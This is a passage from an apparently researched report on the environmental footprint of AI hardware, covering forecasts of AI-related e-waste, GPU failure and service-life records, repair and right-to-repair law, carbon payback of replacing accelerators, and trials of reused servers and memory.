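BAN compares its forecast with "the most widely cited academic projection". BAN's arithmetic fits de Vries-Gao's upper figure of 224,800 tonnes, since 8.6 and 13.1 million tonnes are 38 and 58 times that amount. BAN's forecast is only three to five times Wang's highest scenario.

BAN's summary splits the total into data centres and other equipment for 2050 but not for 2030. The 2030 split below is reconstructed from the reported inputs, assuming that all 219 gigawatts are in steady operation, servers last two and a half years and everything else in the data centre lasts five.

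| Step | Million tonnes a year | Multiplied by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries-Gao's upper estimate, AI servers | 0.22 | | |
| BAN's inputs, servers and racks only | 0.8 | 3.5 | assumptions |
| Plus the other data-centre equipment | 3.5 | 4.3 | scope |
| Plus equipment outside data centres | 8.6 to 13.1 | 2.5 to 3.8 | scope |

Wider scope therefore explains a factor of 11 to 16, and different assumptions about the same servers explain a factor of about 3.5. Part of the 3.5 comes from counting all data centres, although McKinsey attributes only about 70% of 2030 demand to AI.

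BAN's forecast also depends on how soon the equipment in the scope rows wears out or becomes obsolete. Operators have usually kept cooling plant and power equipment for 15 years or more, but BAN expects shorter lives because old power systems cannot feed racks that draw 50 to 140 kilowatts instead of 5 to 15. If the non-server equipment lasted 15 years, it would add about 0.9 million tonnes of waste a year instead of 2.7 million.

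Accounting for when equipment retires lowers the data-centre figure further. Cooling equipment retired in 2030 after five years of use was installed in 2025, when the world had well under half of the projected 219 gigawatts. Power equipment installed when the AI boom began in 2023 would reach the end of an eight-year cycle in 2031. However, BAN leaves out possible early replacements when data centres switch to liquid cooling, new batteries or superconducting power lines, which could bring some of this waste forward.

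BAN's rule also assumes that operators discard whole servers. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of software that sorts used data-centre parts, describes operators as replacing accelerators at every upgrade, long before they retire the server. NVIDIA's eight-GPU B200 baseboard weighs 32 kilograms and its complete B200 server weighs 142, so an operator who replaced only the baseboard would discard less than a quarter of the mass that BAN's rule assumes. The rule may be closer to practice for the largest machines, though, because new accelerators often need more power and cooling than an old server can supply.

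### Does AI make phones and computers obsolete?

By the reconstruction above, more than half of BAN's 2030 total has to come from outside data centres, or 5.1 million tonnes in the low case and 9.6 million in the high case. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* estimated that the world produced 4.6 million tonnes of waste from small computing and telecommunications equipment in 2022, including phones, desktop computers, routers and printers. Screens, televisions, laptops and tablets added 5.9 million tonnes.

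BAN adds its estimate of AI waste to the conventional trend. To add 5.1 million tonnes a year to the 10.5 million, AI would have to shorten the average life of all these devices by about a third, and to add 9.6 million, by almost half. A one-time wave of early replacements could produce a similar peak in a single year but could not sustain it.

Some evidence is consistent with BAN's view. Apple's built-in AI features do not run on iPhones older than the 15 Pro, and Microsoft's "Copilot+" label requires a PC with a fast AI processor and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Owners who want those features have a reason to upgrade.

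But the most popular AI services run in data centres, so a ten-year-old laptop with a browser can use them. A better-documented reason for scrapping PCs, which has little to do with AI, is that Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many older machines lack the security hardware that Windows 11 requires. AI also gives people a reason to keep old phones and computers, because data centres have bought so much memory that its price has risen, which makes new devices more expensive.

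AI may still cause some devices to be discarded early, but this evidence makes it very unlikely that the average device will lose a third of its life by 2030. Without that assumption, BAN's total falls to 3.5 million tonnes or less.

### A check against 2025 sales

The sales data covered earlier add up to about 9 million accelerators in 2025. NVIDIA lists the DGX H100, a complete server with eight GPUs, at 130 kilograms, or 16.3 per GPU. Its GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and weighs 1.36 tonnes, including host processors, switches, power shelves and the frame. That is 18.9 kilograms per GPU, only 16% more than the server.

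Multiplying these weights per accelerator by 9 million gives 147,000 to 170,000 tonnes of AI servers for the year. This assumes that other companies' servers weigh as much per accelerator as NVIDIA's, and it leaves out separate storage and network equipment.

BAN's figure for mass per gigawatt is also probably about right, at least for servers. According to Epoch AI's figures, the accelerators sold in 2025 need up to about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. At BAN's rate, that capacity would contain 1.4 million tonnes of equipment, of which 13%, or 182,000 tonnes, would be servers and racks, which is close to the count from sales. But if operators scrapped everything installed for the 2025 accelerators in a single year, including the cooling and power systems, the waste would be a sixth of BAN's lower forecast for 2030.

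Servers bought in 2025 become waste in 2030 if they last five years. The next table compares that result with the forecasts and with the projection of 82 million tonnes of e-waste worldwide in 2030, quoted in *E-Waste-Bench*.

| Estimate for 2030 | Million tonnes | Share of all e-waste |
|---|---|---|
| De Vries-Gao, AI servers | 0.13 to 0.22 | 0.2 to 0.3% |
| 2025 sales, five-year life | 0.15 to 0.17 | 0.2% |
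| Wang and colleagues, AI servers | 0.4 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 3% |
| BAN, data centres and other devices | 8.6 to 13.1 | 10 to 16% |

The sales check supports de Vries-Gao's estimate, although the two are not fully independent because both start from the number of chips the industry makes. Servers bought in 2026 would retire in 2030 if they last four years. If companies bought 50% more servers in 2026 than in 2025, the waste in 2030 would be 220,000 to 255,000 tonnes, around or slightly above his upper limit.

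Wang's highest scenario is 2.5 million tonnes of waste in 2030. If servers last three years, that would require 2.5 million tonnes of new servers in 2027, or 130 to 155 million accelerators at the masses above, about 15 times the 2025 figure. The lowest scenario would require 21 to 25 million accelerators, which two years of strong growth could reach.

Even BAN's share may overstate how its forecast compares with ordinary e-waste, because official definitions of e-waste do not always include buildings' fixed equipment. The European Union's e-waste directive, for example, excludes large fixed installations. ServerNews also quotes a BAN figure of 2,700 tonnes of copper cable and busbar per 100 megawatts of data centre, but this is valuable scrap that a demolition contractor has good reason to sell.

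### What would show which forecast was nearer

Sales figures will be the first check on Wang's forecast. If companies buy fewer than 20 million accelerators in 2027, even its lowest scenario for 2030 will be too high, unless servers become much heavier or last less than three years.

The H100 went on sale in 2022, and the age at which operators retire it will show whether three or five years is the better assumption. If many of these GPUs reach recyclers in 2026, that would support the three years assumed by Wang and BAN. If many are still in paid use in 2028, that would support de Vries-Gao's five years. De Vries-Gao notes that companies do not publish their installed servers, configurations or replacement cycles, so the evidence will have to come from recyclers, resellers and whatever the companies disclose.

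The most useful evidence for BAN's data-centre figure would be a weighed inventory of the cooling, cable and power equipment removed during a few upgrades of existing sites, recording its age and the tonnes removed per megawatt of new racks. For phones and computers, researchers would need surveys of how old devices are when discarded and why their owners replaced them. The United Nations totals alone cannot show whether AI is shortening device lifetimes, because statisticians calculate the totals from sales and assumed lifetimes. If AI did shorten the life of phones, the totals would not reflect it until someone measured the new lifetimes and put them into the model.

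## Operators' records: service life, repair and when replacement pays

The footprint per hour of work and the waste forecasts depend on how long hardware lasts. Operators' records are the best evidence of this, but "lifetime" can mean three things in them. An accelerator's physical life ends when it fails and is not repaired. Its economic life ends when the owner can earn more by giving its space and electricity to newer hardware. Its accounting life is the period over which the owner writes off the purchase price. A card may run for years after it has been fully written off, or be removed while it still works because its replacement earns more per kilowatt.

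### Where the one-to-three-year figure comes from

In *From FLOPs to Footprints*, Falk and colleagues estimate that a data-centre GPU typically lasts around three years, or one to two years under constant heavy use. They base this on failures in the Titan supercomputer, interruptions in Meta's training of Llama 3, and a remark by an anonymous Google employee.

Titan ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 NVIDIA K20X cards. At first it had about one failure a week, fewer than expected. Failures began to rise in the second half of 2015, and at the peak Titan lost an average of 12 nodes (servers with one GPU each) a day (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*). The laboratory, NVIDIA and Cray, which built Titan, traced the problem to a manufacturing fault on the card, outside the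 GPU chip.

The faulty part was a resistor without protection against sulphur. Silver in the resistor turned into silver sulphide, which eventually broke the circuit, according to Wang, Oral and colleagues in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*. This could happen even when the card was not computing, because an electrical current through the part was enough. Heat made the problem worse, and cards at the top of a cabinet, furthest from the cold air, failed sooner. Titan's failures are therefore weak evidence about how long GPUs last in general, because they reflect one bad component in warm cabinets.

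The 2.8 years around which Falk and colleagues say the failures clustered is also the wrong statistic for a lifetime, because it leaves out the cards that didn't fail. If five cards out of a hundred fail, all at 2.8 years, the average age at failure is 2.8 years even though the other 95 are still running.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the 19,319 Titan cards installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 failed, with failures peaking near 3.5 years, and 15,099 had no recorded failure. Some of the 15,099 would not have reached old age, because the laboratory removed many cards as a precaution. Only a few of the newer cards failed. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 card-years of service, so the 4,220 failures come to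 about 4% a year, even with the defect.

The Llama 3 evidence has a different weakness, because it counts interruptions to a training job rather than card failures. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one for every 5.8 card-years of running. A job on thousands of cards stops when any one of them has a problem, but it can also stop for reasons unrelated to the cards. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes 41% of the interruptions to software and network problems.

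The third support comes from a screenshot that an anonymous investor posted in 2024, according to *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* by the software engineer Sean Goedecke. In it, a "GenAI principal architect" at Google guesses that under high utilisation "the lifespan will be three years at most", but gives no failure counts. The screenshot probably comes from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for interviews, which rewards confident answers. Goedecke is arguing for a longer lifespan, but his point about the source still holds.

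### Failure records from newer fleets

The most direct evidence is a count of cards that technicians physically replaced. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports six replacements in total on Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois, among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days.

| Fleet | What the operator counted | Events per 100 cards per year |
|---|---|---|
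| Titan, older K20X cards | failures, mostly from the bad resistor | about 4 |
| Llama 3 job, 16,384 H100s | interruptions due to GPUs or their memory | about 9 |
| Later training job, about 32,000 GPUs | interruptions due to GPUs or their memory | about 3 |
| Delta, A100 | cards replaced | 0.36 |
| Delta, H100 | cards replaced | 0.82 |

The third row uses data from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) and assumes eight GPUs per server. GPU computing faults were once the top cause of interruptions in that job, but they fell to fourth after engineers fixed specific failure modes and isolated faulty cards more quickly. High-bandwidth memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions.

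The Delta rates have large error margins. Two replacements among the H100s are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 3% a year, and 146 days is too short to reveal wear. Delta's cards are also used less heavily than those of a company that trains models around the clock. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same system, reports average utilisation of about 51% for the A100s and 20% for the H100s, which were still new. But even at a steady 3% a year, 83% of cards would survive for six years, and at the A100 rate 98% would.

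*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If these rates are the share of servers affected, they are about ten times the rate that Delta's card replacements imply for a server with eight accelerators. Failures in network cards, cables, memory modules, drives and power supplies may account for most of the gap. Such a failure stops the server but does not necessarily mean that an accelerator must be recycled.

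Newer cards may be less reliable than older ones. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per card as A100s. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which would explain most of the difference. The case for a six-year physical life is strong for the A100 and reasonable for the H100. It is untested for later cards, because no one has yet published multi-year replacement counts for Blackwell.

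Unreliable GPUs add to the footprint even if they never fail permanently, because the spares they require have to be manufactured. Cui and colleagues simulated a large job on servers with the same availability as Delta's, which were down for about seven minutes a day, and found that an operator would need 5 to 20% more GPUs to cover the failures. Raising availability from 99.5 to 99.9% would cut the extra hardware by three quarters.

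### Economic life and the accounts

Cloud companies usually retire accelerators that still work. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, when the model was nine years old by Zeoli's count. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 at eight years, and both companies dropped the K80 at about seven. The chief executive of Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that the division had never retired an A100 server, and Google has reported eight-year-old TPUs in full use. These are the ages of the models, and individual chips can be younger. A V100 bought in 2021 was only about four years old when Azure withdrew it. Executives also have an interest in showing that old chips keep their value. Still, accelerators can clearly stay in service for six years.

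When a working card becomes uneconomic depends largely on the electricity supply. An H100 draws 700 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running it is profitable as long as it rents for more than that plus the cost of cooling, staff and the rest of the server. But if the site has no spare power, the operator can add new cards only by removing old ones. One megawatt can feed about 1,430 H100s or 1,000 B200s, and the B200s do 61% more sixteen-bit arithmetic in total. An operator with plenty of customers therefore has a reason to replace H100s that still make a profit.

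Operators move older cards to less demanding work. The analyst firm theCUBE Research forecasts that a GPU will train large models for two years, answer users' requests for two more, and then run jobs that can wait. This forecast fits the ages at which cloud companies have withdrawn their cards.

Accounting lives have also lengthened. In 2021 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all depreciated their servers over four years. By 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft used six years and Meta five and a half. Amazon went to six, then returned to five for some of its servers because of the pace of AI development. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry considers these periods too long and estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees, arguing that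 software can keep old hardware productive.

The dispute is financial, and neither side's argument depends on cards breaking down. Rajgopal argues that old chips still working doesn't prove the accounts right, because a chip can work for eight years but lose most of its earning power in three. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the companies' estimates reasonable but criticises American accounting rules for not requiring them to depreciate parts separately. A company can therefore give a server's accelerators, case and power supplies the same life, although the case could easily outlast two sets of accelerators. Depreciation periods show how long companies plan to use their servers on average, but they are poor evidence of when an accelerator wears out.

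### Repair, from a restart to the sealed package

Many faults can be fixed without a spare part. *Leto* reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures among 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. Some of the remaining faults need only a reset of the card or a reboot of the server. On Delta, a reboot clears errors in the GPU system processor, a small helper chip that Cui and colleagues found to be the most vulnerable part of the GPU hardware. Recovery can still be slow, and in one case it took 23 hours to return the server to service.

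The card can also make limited repairs to its memory. When a row develops an uncorrectable error, the card redirects the data to a spare row. If that section of memory has no spares left, the repair fails. Delta's engineers replace cards that repeatedly report this failure.

When a restart or reset doesn't fix a fault, technicians replace the faulty module. They can swap a drive, a power supply or an accelerator module and have the server running again the same day. Larger modules take more working hardware out of service along with the faulty part. Technicians can remove a single accelerator from an eight-GPU server, but NVIDIA's GB200 board carries two GPUs and a host processor, so a fault in one can take all three out of service.

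A workshop can then repair the module by replacing a part on its circuit board, such as a resistor, a capacitor or a power module. This takes a hot-air soldering station, a circuit diagram and a way to test the result under load. On Titan, the laboratory and its suppliers could not easily repair the tiny resistor, so they replaced about 9,500 whole modules. If each had a footprint of 60 kilograms of CO2e, the bottom of ADEME's range for eight more recent cards, the replacements caused about 570 tonnes of emissions.

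Parts were also hard to find because NVIDIA had stopped making the K20X, and the laboratory could replace only about half of the cards. It chose which to replace using an NVIDIA model that predicted failures from age, location and heat, with a peak accuracy above 90%. The remaining old cards failed about five times as often as the replacements, so the laboratory changed its scheduling software to send the largest jobs to the newer cards, and small jobs and those that needed no GPU to machines with old cards. This kept thousands of unreliable accelerators useful for two more years.

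Repair shops can't practically fix a faulty package. Thousands of microscopic solder joints connect the processor and the memory stacks to the interposer, and a hard resin fills the gaps between them. Heating the package enough to remove one bad memory stack would risk damaging everything else in it. Making the processor and memory accounts for the largest part of an accelerator's manufacturing footprint. Repair can therefore avoid the emissions from making new ones only when the fault is elsewhere on the card.

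Operators also trust repaired machines less. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster with thousands of GPUs on which the Chinese phone maker vivo trains models. Machines that have failed before tend to fail again, even after repair, so vivo's engineers keep them out of large training jobs. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues found the same pattern in memory errors on Summit, Titan's successor, and suspect that manufacturing differences cause it. A card too unreliable for a job across thousands of GPUs may still work well for a single-GPU job, where a failure wastes only one card's time.

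### Returns, repair shops and the law

NVIDIA does not publish how many cards customers return or what it does with them. Its accounts show only the money set aside for product warranties, which was about $1.3 billion at the end of fiscal 2025. That was four times as much as a year earlier, while revenue had roughly doubled. More failures, higher prices per replacement or known defects in new products could explain the increase, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. A count of returned cards, sorted by fault and by whether NVIDIA repaired or scrapped them, would be far more useful.

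The best evidence on independent repair comes from China, where American export rules prevent NVIDIA from servicing its most powerful cards. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing A100s, H100s and similar products. One said it repaired up to 500 a month and had a room for 256 servers to test them. Another charged about a tenth of a card's original price for a repair. The companies diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory, replace broken parts and fix fans. They said cards that had run around the clock for years were failing more often.

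These numbers come from the repairers themselves, and nobody has published a success rate or tracked the repaired cards afterwards. The report does show that skilled people can repair many accelerator faults without the manufacturer's help. Owners in Shenzhen pay for these repairs because a legal replacement is hard to get. Elsewhere, an owner under warranty gets a replacement from the manufacturer, and an owner out of warranty may prefer a newer card, so the obstacle to repair there is at least partly economic.

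Independent repairers also lack circuit diagrams, which NVIDIA does not publish for its accelerators, and the cards accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Software support also limits how long the cards stay useful. In August 2025, version 13 of CUDA, the NVIDIA software that most AI programs depend on, dropped the generation that includes the V100. Owners can stay on older versions, but they gradually lose access to new AI software.

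Right-to-repair laws do little to change this for data centres:

- New York's law exempts products that manufacturers sell only under contracts with businesses or governments, which describes most AI servers.
- California's law covers household appliances and consumer electronics.
- Minnesota and Colorado have broader laws that can reach business equipment, with exceptions.
- The European Union's repair directive, in force in member states since July 2026, names servers among its products but gives rights only to consumers.

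Right-to-repair laws generally require a manufacturer to share the parts, tools and manuals that it gives its authorised repairers. If those repairers only replace modules, independent shops may have no right to the diagrams they need to repair boards.

The EU's ecodesign rules for servers, Regulation 2019/424, are less well known but probably matter more. They require manufacturers to build servers so that people can remove memory, processors, graphics cards and power supplies for repair or reuse, and to keep firmware available for at least eight years after selling the last unit of a model. Neither requirement makes an accelerator's own board easier to repair.

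### When a new card repays its carbon footprint

Longer life is not always better for the climate, because newer accelerators do more work per kilowatt-hour. A simple rule gives the point at which replacement pays:

payback time = embodied emissions of the new unit / yearly emissions saved for the same work

A B200 has a footprint of 284 kilograms of CO2e and draws 1,000 watts. It can do about as much sixteen-bit arithmetic as 2.3 H100s, which together draw 1,610 watts, so replacing them saves 610 watts, or about 5,340 kilowatt-hours a year if the chips run non-stop. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, this avoids 2.1 tonnes a year and offsets the B200's footprint in about seven weeks. On a very clean grid, at 0.03 kilograms, it takes about 1.8 years.

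The calculation rightly leaves out the emissions from making the old cards, because retiring them cannot undo those emissions. Carbon accounting often obscures this. *Advancing Environmental Sustainability in Data Centers via Carbon Depreciation Models* (2024) compared a four-year-old V100 server with a new A10G server, spreading the embodied emissions of each over six years. The new server looked better when those emissions were divided equally among the years, but the old one looked better under the three other methods tested. The choice of method doesn't change the emissions that reach the atmosphere, so a buyer should compare only future emissions.

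The result of seven weeks is sensitive to its assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Assumption | Payback at 0.4 kg per kWh | Payback at 0.03 kg per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only, non-stop work | 7 weeks | 1.8 years |
| Cards work half the time, no power when idle | 14 weeks | 3.5 years |
| B200 does the work of only 1.5 H100s | 1.6 years | 22 years |
| Operator replaces complete servers | 4 months | 4 years |
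| Old cards keep running on extra work | never | never |

The third row matters most for an individual user, because the ratio of 2.3 compares the cards' peak speeds and programs differ in how well they use a new card. If a B200 replaces fewer than 1.43 H100s, it saves no electricity. The fourth row uses the *Green500* cluster's 1.2 tonnes per GPU and the maximum power of NVIDIA's complete servers, which is 10.2 kilowatts for eight H100s and 14.3 kilowatts for eight B200s.

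The last row may be the most realistic. The rule assumes that the operator switches the old cards off and does no additional work with the new one. During a boom, operators tend to keep both running or sell the old cards to someone who will use them. The B200 then adds its 284 kilograms of emissions, plus up to 3.5 tonnes a year from electricity. Reselling the old cards can still save emissions if the buyers would otherwise have bought new ones, but judging that requires evidence about the second-hand market.

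*Toward Sustainable HPC* (2023) finds a similar pattern in earlier generations, comparing upgrades between servers with P100, V100 and A100 cards. The new hardware raises emissions at first, but they usually fall below those of the old server later. How soon depends strongly on the source of the electricity.

### Six years with one small server

The most detailed test of replacement choices, *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, covers a single machine. Researchers in France trained an image-recognition model on eight NVIDIA cards from five generations and measured the server's electricity use with a wattmeter. They then calculated the environmental impact a laboratory would have had between 2021 and 2026 if it had started with a server and a 2080 Ti card from 2019 and either kept the card or replaced it. The next table gives their results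 for Germany with a constant daily amount of work. The old card is initially busy 30% of the time under the low workload and 90% under the high one.

| Choice | Low workload, kg CO2e | High workload, kg CO2e | Metal depletion, g antimony equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old card, update software | 1,956 | 3,872 | 84 |
| Keep the old card and old software | 2,409 | 5,232 | 84 |
| Keep the old card, never switch the server off | 3,213 | 4,490 | 84 |
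| New card in 2021 | 1,958 | 3,373 | 92 |
| New cards in 2021 and 2024 | 2,146 | 3,482 | 100 |
| New card and new server both times | 4,506 | 5,842 | 308 |

One new card cuts emissions by 13% under the high workload and makes no difference under the low one. The second new card raises emissions in both cases. Based on the table and the study's figures for embodied emissions, the first upgrade takes about two years to offset its embodied carbon under the high workload, and the second would take almost six. These times are much longer than seven weeks mainly because each new card replaces one card instead of 2.3 and saves little electricity in absolute terms.

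Updating software and turning machines off helped as much as new hardware. Newer arithmetic formats, compilation and a faster method for one key step together quadrupled the number of images processed per joule on the same card. Some of these techniques need a recent card, though, which is one way software makes old hardware obsolete. Replacing the whole server was by far the worst choice, since parts other than the card had little effect on efficiency.

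Growth in workload affected emissions more than any other factor. In a scenario where the laboratory keeps each new card busy 90% of the time, emissions were 4.7 tonnes higher in Germany and 8.9 tonnes higher in Poland than with a constant workload. Upgrades saved at most 1.2 tonnes in Poland. The extra emissions were small in Sweden, which has clean electricity.

The study covers one type of model on a desktop-sized server, presents its manufacturing figures as orders of magnitude, and leaves out cooling. Its ranking of choices for a laboratory is probably sound, but its payback times do not apply to a data centre full of H100s.

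### Carbon against metals

In the French study, metal depletion rose with every purchase, whatever the workload, because the researchers treated the metals used to generate electricity as negligible. Lees-Perasso and colleagues counted those metals for the A100, which makes it possible to apply the payback rule to impacts other than carbon.

If the B200 had the same manufacturing and disposal impacts as the A100 and saved 5,340 kilowatt-hours of French electricity a year, it would take about 4 years to offset its toxicity to freshwater life, about 11 to offset its metal depletion and nearly 400 to offset its cancer-related toxicity. These estimates are rough, and a B200 probably contains more metal than an A100, but no plausible correction would let the new card offset its metal depletion or cancer-related toxicity within its service life.

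For a fixed amount of work, replacing cards every three years instead of six roughly doubles the metals used and toxic emissions released each year in making them, but on a coal-heavy grid it may cut carbon emissions considerably. The choice depends on which harm matters more. It gets easier as electricity becomes cleaner, because a new card saves less carbon while the metals and toxic emissions from making it stay the same. On a very clean grid, keeping working cards for longer adds little carbon and avoids the damage from mining and refining.

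## Trials of reused and refurbished servers, memory and accelerators

Reuse reduces the damage from manufacturing only as far as used machines and parts replace new ones. Analysts call this displacement and calculate the saving as follows:

saving = impact of a new unit × share of sales displaced − extra energy and refurbishing

If a dealer sells 100 used cards and 40 of the buyers would otherwise have bought a new one, the displaced share is 0.4. Engineers can measure the other quantities in a trial, but in most trials they assume that the share is 1.

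### A cluster of discarded GPUs

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built DumpsterCluster, a cluster of 128 V100 cards, entirely from second-hand parts and used it to serve language models for a year. The cluster cost $32,000 in 2024, and the same parts would have cost $22,000 by March 2026. A new server with eight B200s costs $600,000.

Each V100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so the team wrote software that splits the model into as many as 80 consecutive stages, each on its own card. Each card passes only the output of its layers to the next, which suits the slow links between old cards. The host processors move this data while the cards keep computing.

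The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model on requests with a long prompt and a short answer. The electricity figures are calculated from the published carbon footprints. The lower carbon figure for the V100s excludes emissions from their manufacture.

| Hardware | Tokens per second | kWh per million tokens | g CO2e per million tokens, Chinese grid | Same, wind power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
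| 128 V100s, used | 1,512 | 1.69 | 985 to 1,015 | 17 to 46 |
| 8 A100s (80 GB) | 8,642 | 0.10 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 8 H100s | 19,885 | 0.06 | 33 | 0.8 |
| 8 B200s | 37,045 | 0.04 | 25 | 0.6 |

The B200 server costs 27 times as much as the V100 cluster but is 24 times as fast, so the used V100s are only about 10% cheaper per unit of speed. They also need 40 times as much electricity per token. Over three years, the V100s are cheaper than the B200s at Chinese industrial electricity prices and more expensive at American ones. Second-hand 80-gigabyte A100s are cheaper than either in both countries.

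The old cards did much better with a model of 8 billion parameters. On the same type of request, the cluster produced 224,000 tokens per second, 3.6 times as many as a single B200, but its carbon footprint per token was still 3.7 times as high on the Chinese grid.

The V100s did not beat new hardware on carbon in any of the published cases. They came closest with the small model on wind power, where they tied with an H100 if the carbon from making the V100s was counted as zero, though a B200 was still better.

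Two doubtful inputs affect this result in opposite directions. The published figures imply that the V100 cluster draws 9.2 kilowatts, including cooling, whatever the task. That is about 60 watts per card before cooling, or a fifth of the V100's rated 300 watts. The same calculation gives almost 60% of rated power for the H100 and B200, so the V100 cluster's real electricity use is probably higher. The other doubtful input is Cao and colleagues' estimate of only 34 kilograms of CO2e for the processor and memory of an H100; NVIDIA reports 164 kilograms for the whole accelerator.

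A more generous test uses the reported energy use and the *Green500* cluster's 1.2 tonnes per new GPU. Over five years at full load, the V100s would have a smaller carbon footprint than new H100s on the small model if the electricity emitted less than about 39 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the limit is about 2 grams, well below the 10 grams the team assumes for wind power.

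Reliability was a smaller problem. In a year, the team replaced one GPU, five host processors and two network cards, and cleared another 50 incidents with resets. They had installed 10% more cards than they needed. They had also stress-tested the used parts beforehand and rejected the weak ones, so the failure rate describes only V100s that passed screening.

### Old memory and drives in new servers

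Ordinary server memory improves more slowly than accelerators, so old modules stay useful longer. But DDR4 modules, the generation now leaving data centres, do not fit into DDR5 servers' memory slots. A newer standard, Compute Express Link (CXL), solves this by connecting memory through expansion-card slots.

In *Designing Cloud Servers for Lower Carbon*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2024) used CXL in prototype servers for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The servers, called GreenSKUs, have no accelerators. The baseline was a standard server with 80 processor cores and all new parts. The team first replaced the processor with a more efficient 128-core model, then some of the memory with old DDR4, and finally most of the storage with old solid-state drives.

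| Design | Operational saving per core | Embodied saving per core | Total saving per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient processor | 29% | 14% | 23% |
| Same, with reused memory | 23% | 25% | 24% |
| Same, with reused memory and drives | 17% | 43% | 28% |

The new processor alone accounts for 23 of the 28 percentage points. Reused parts save a lot of embodied carbon, but their higher electricity use offsets much of that saving. On grids with high emissions, the design without reused parts is better.

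The total saving falls to 15% for a whole cluster, because some programs need extra cores to run as fast as before and others have to stay on standard servers. It falls to 8% for the entire cloud, which also includes storage servers, networks and buildings. If reuse makes up the same share of the cloud-wide saving as of the per-core saving, it accounts for about 1.4 of the 8 percentage points.

Old memory modules and drives proved durable enough to reuse. Wang, Berger and colleagues found that the failure rate of Azure's DDR4 modules stayed flat over seven years after an initial period of higher failures, and accelerated ageing tests suggest it stays flat beyond twelve years. Most drives had more than half of their guaranteed write cycles left after seven years.

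Meta has since put the idea into production. *Vistara*, by Gholkar, Stojkovic and colleagues, describes a chip that Meta designed because the CXL products on sale either came with new memory or did not accept DDR4. Each server has 768 gigabytes of new DDR5 and 256 gigabytes of DDR4, which can come from retired machines. The old memory costs 13% as much per gigabyte as the new memory, but it takes about twice as long to respond when idle and transfers data about a tenth as fast. The operating system therefore moves rarely used data to the old memory, and programs that cannot tolerate the delay can opt out.

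Meta tested reused memory modules on live traffic for at least a week per service, comparing identical servers with the extra memory switched on or off. It needed 25% fewer servers to hold the parameters of machine-learning models, and one caching service handled 25% more requests. Servers that build software each ran 33% more jobs, which would allow 25% fewer servers to do the same work. *Vistara for Hyperscale Efficiency* (Gholkar and Al Maruf, 2026), a set of Meta slides, instead gives a 33% smaller fleet for this service. The slides mention "millions of servers", but Meta does not publish how many reused modules it has installed or how much carbon they have saved.

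These servers run Meta's ordinary services and some machine learning, without large accelerators. Google is applying the idea to AI servers. According to XenoSpectrum's *退役サーバーからDDR4を回収 Googleがメモリ供給防衛へ踏み込む* (2026), a Google supply-chain director said in September 2026 that the company dismantles retired servers and connects their DDR4 to new AI servers. Google has not said how much memory this involves or how it performs. An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory cannot be reused this way because it is sealed into the package.

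### The 2026 memory shortage

High prices did more to spread memory reuse than carbon targets did. By August 2026, DDR5 prices had risen at least fivefold within a year, and tenfold for some models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DDR5价格大涨5-10倍 淘汰的DDR4内存正被重新利用* (2026). These figures come from a repost without price data, so they are only a rough guide. Network World's *Meta reuses old RAM in new servers with custom bridge chip* had earlier warned of a much smaller rise, with prices doubling by the end of 2026 and the shortage lasting until 2027.

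The memory shortage had already led Meta to keep whole machines in service longer, according to ServerNews' *Старая память на новый лад* (2026). In November 2026 the American company Penguin Solutions announced a CXL card that takes old DDR4 modules, giving companies that cannot design their own chip a commercial option (ServerNews' *CXL-карта Penguin Solutions позволит установить DDR4 в современные ИИ-серверы* (2026)).

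Memory reuse may shrink again when the price of new modules falls. Testing, sorting and connecting old modules costs money, so a company that reuses them mainly to save money will stop when new ones are cheap enough.

### Hosts that outlast their accelerators

Reusing single parts requires dismantling the server. An operator can instead keep the host and replace only the accelerators, which improve much faster than the host does. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) modelled this in *EcoServe* for servers that answer requests to language models. They estimate that the host accounts for over half of such a server's embodied carbon, mainly because of its memory, storage and main circuit board. When they measured two common serving programs, only about one of the host's 16 processor cores was busy on average.

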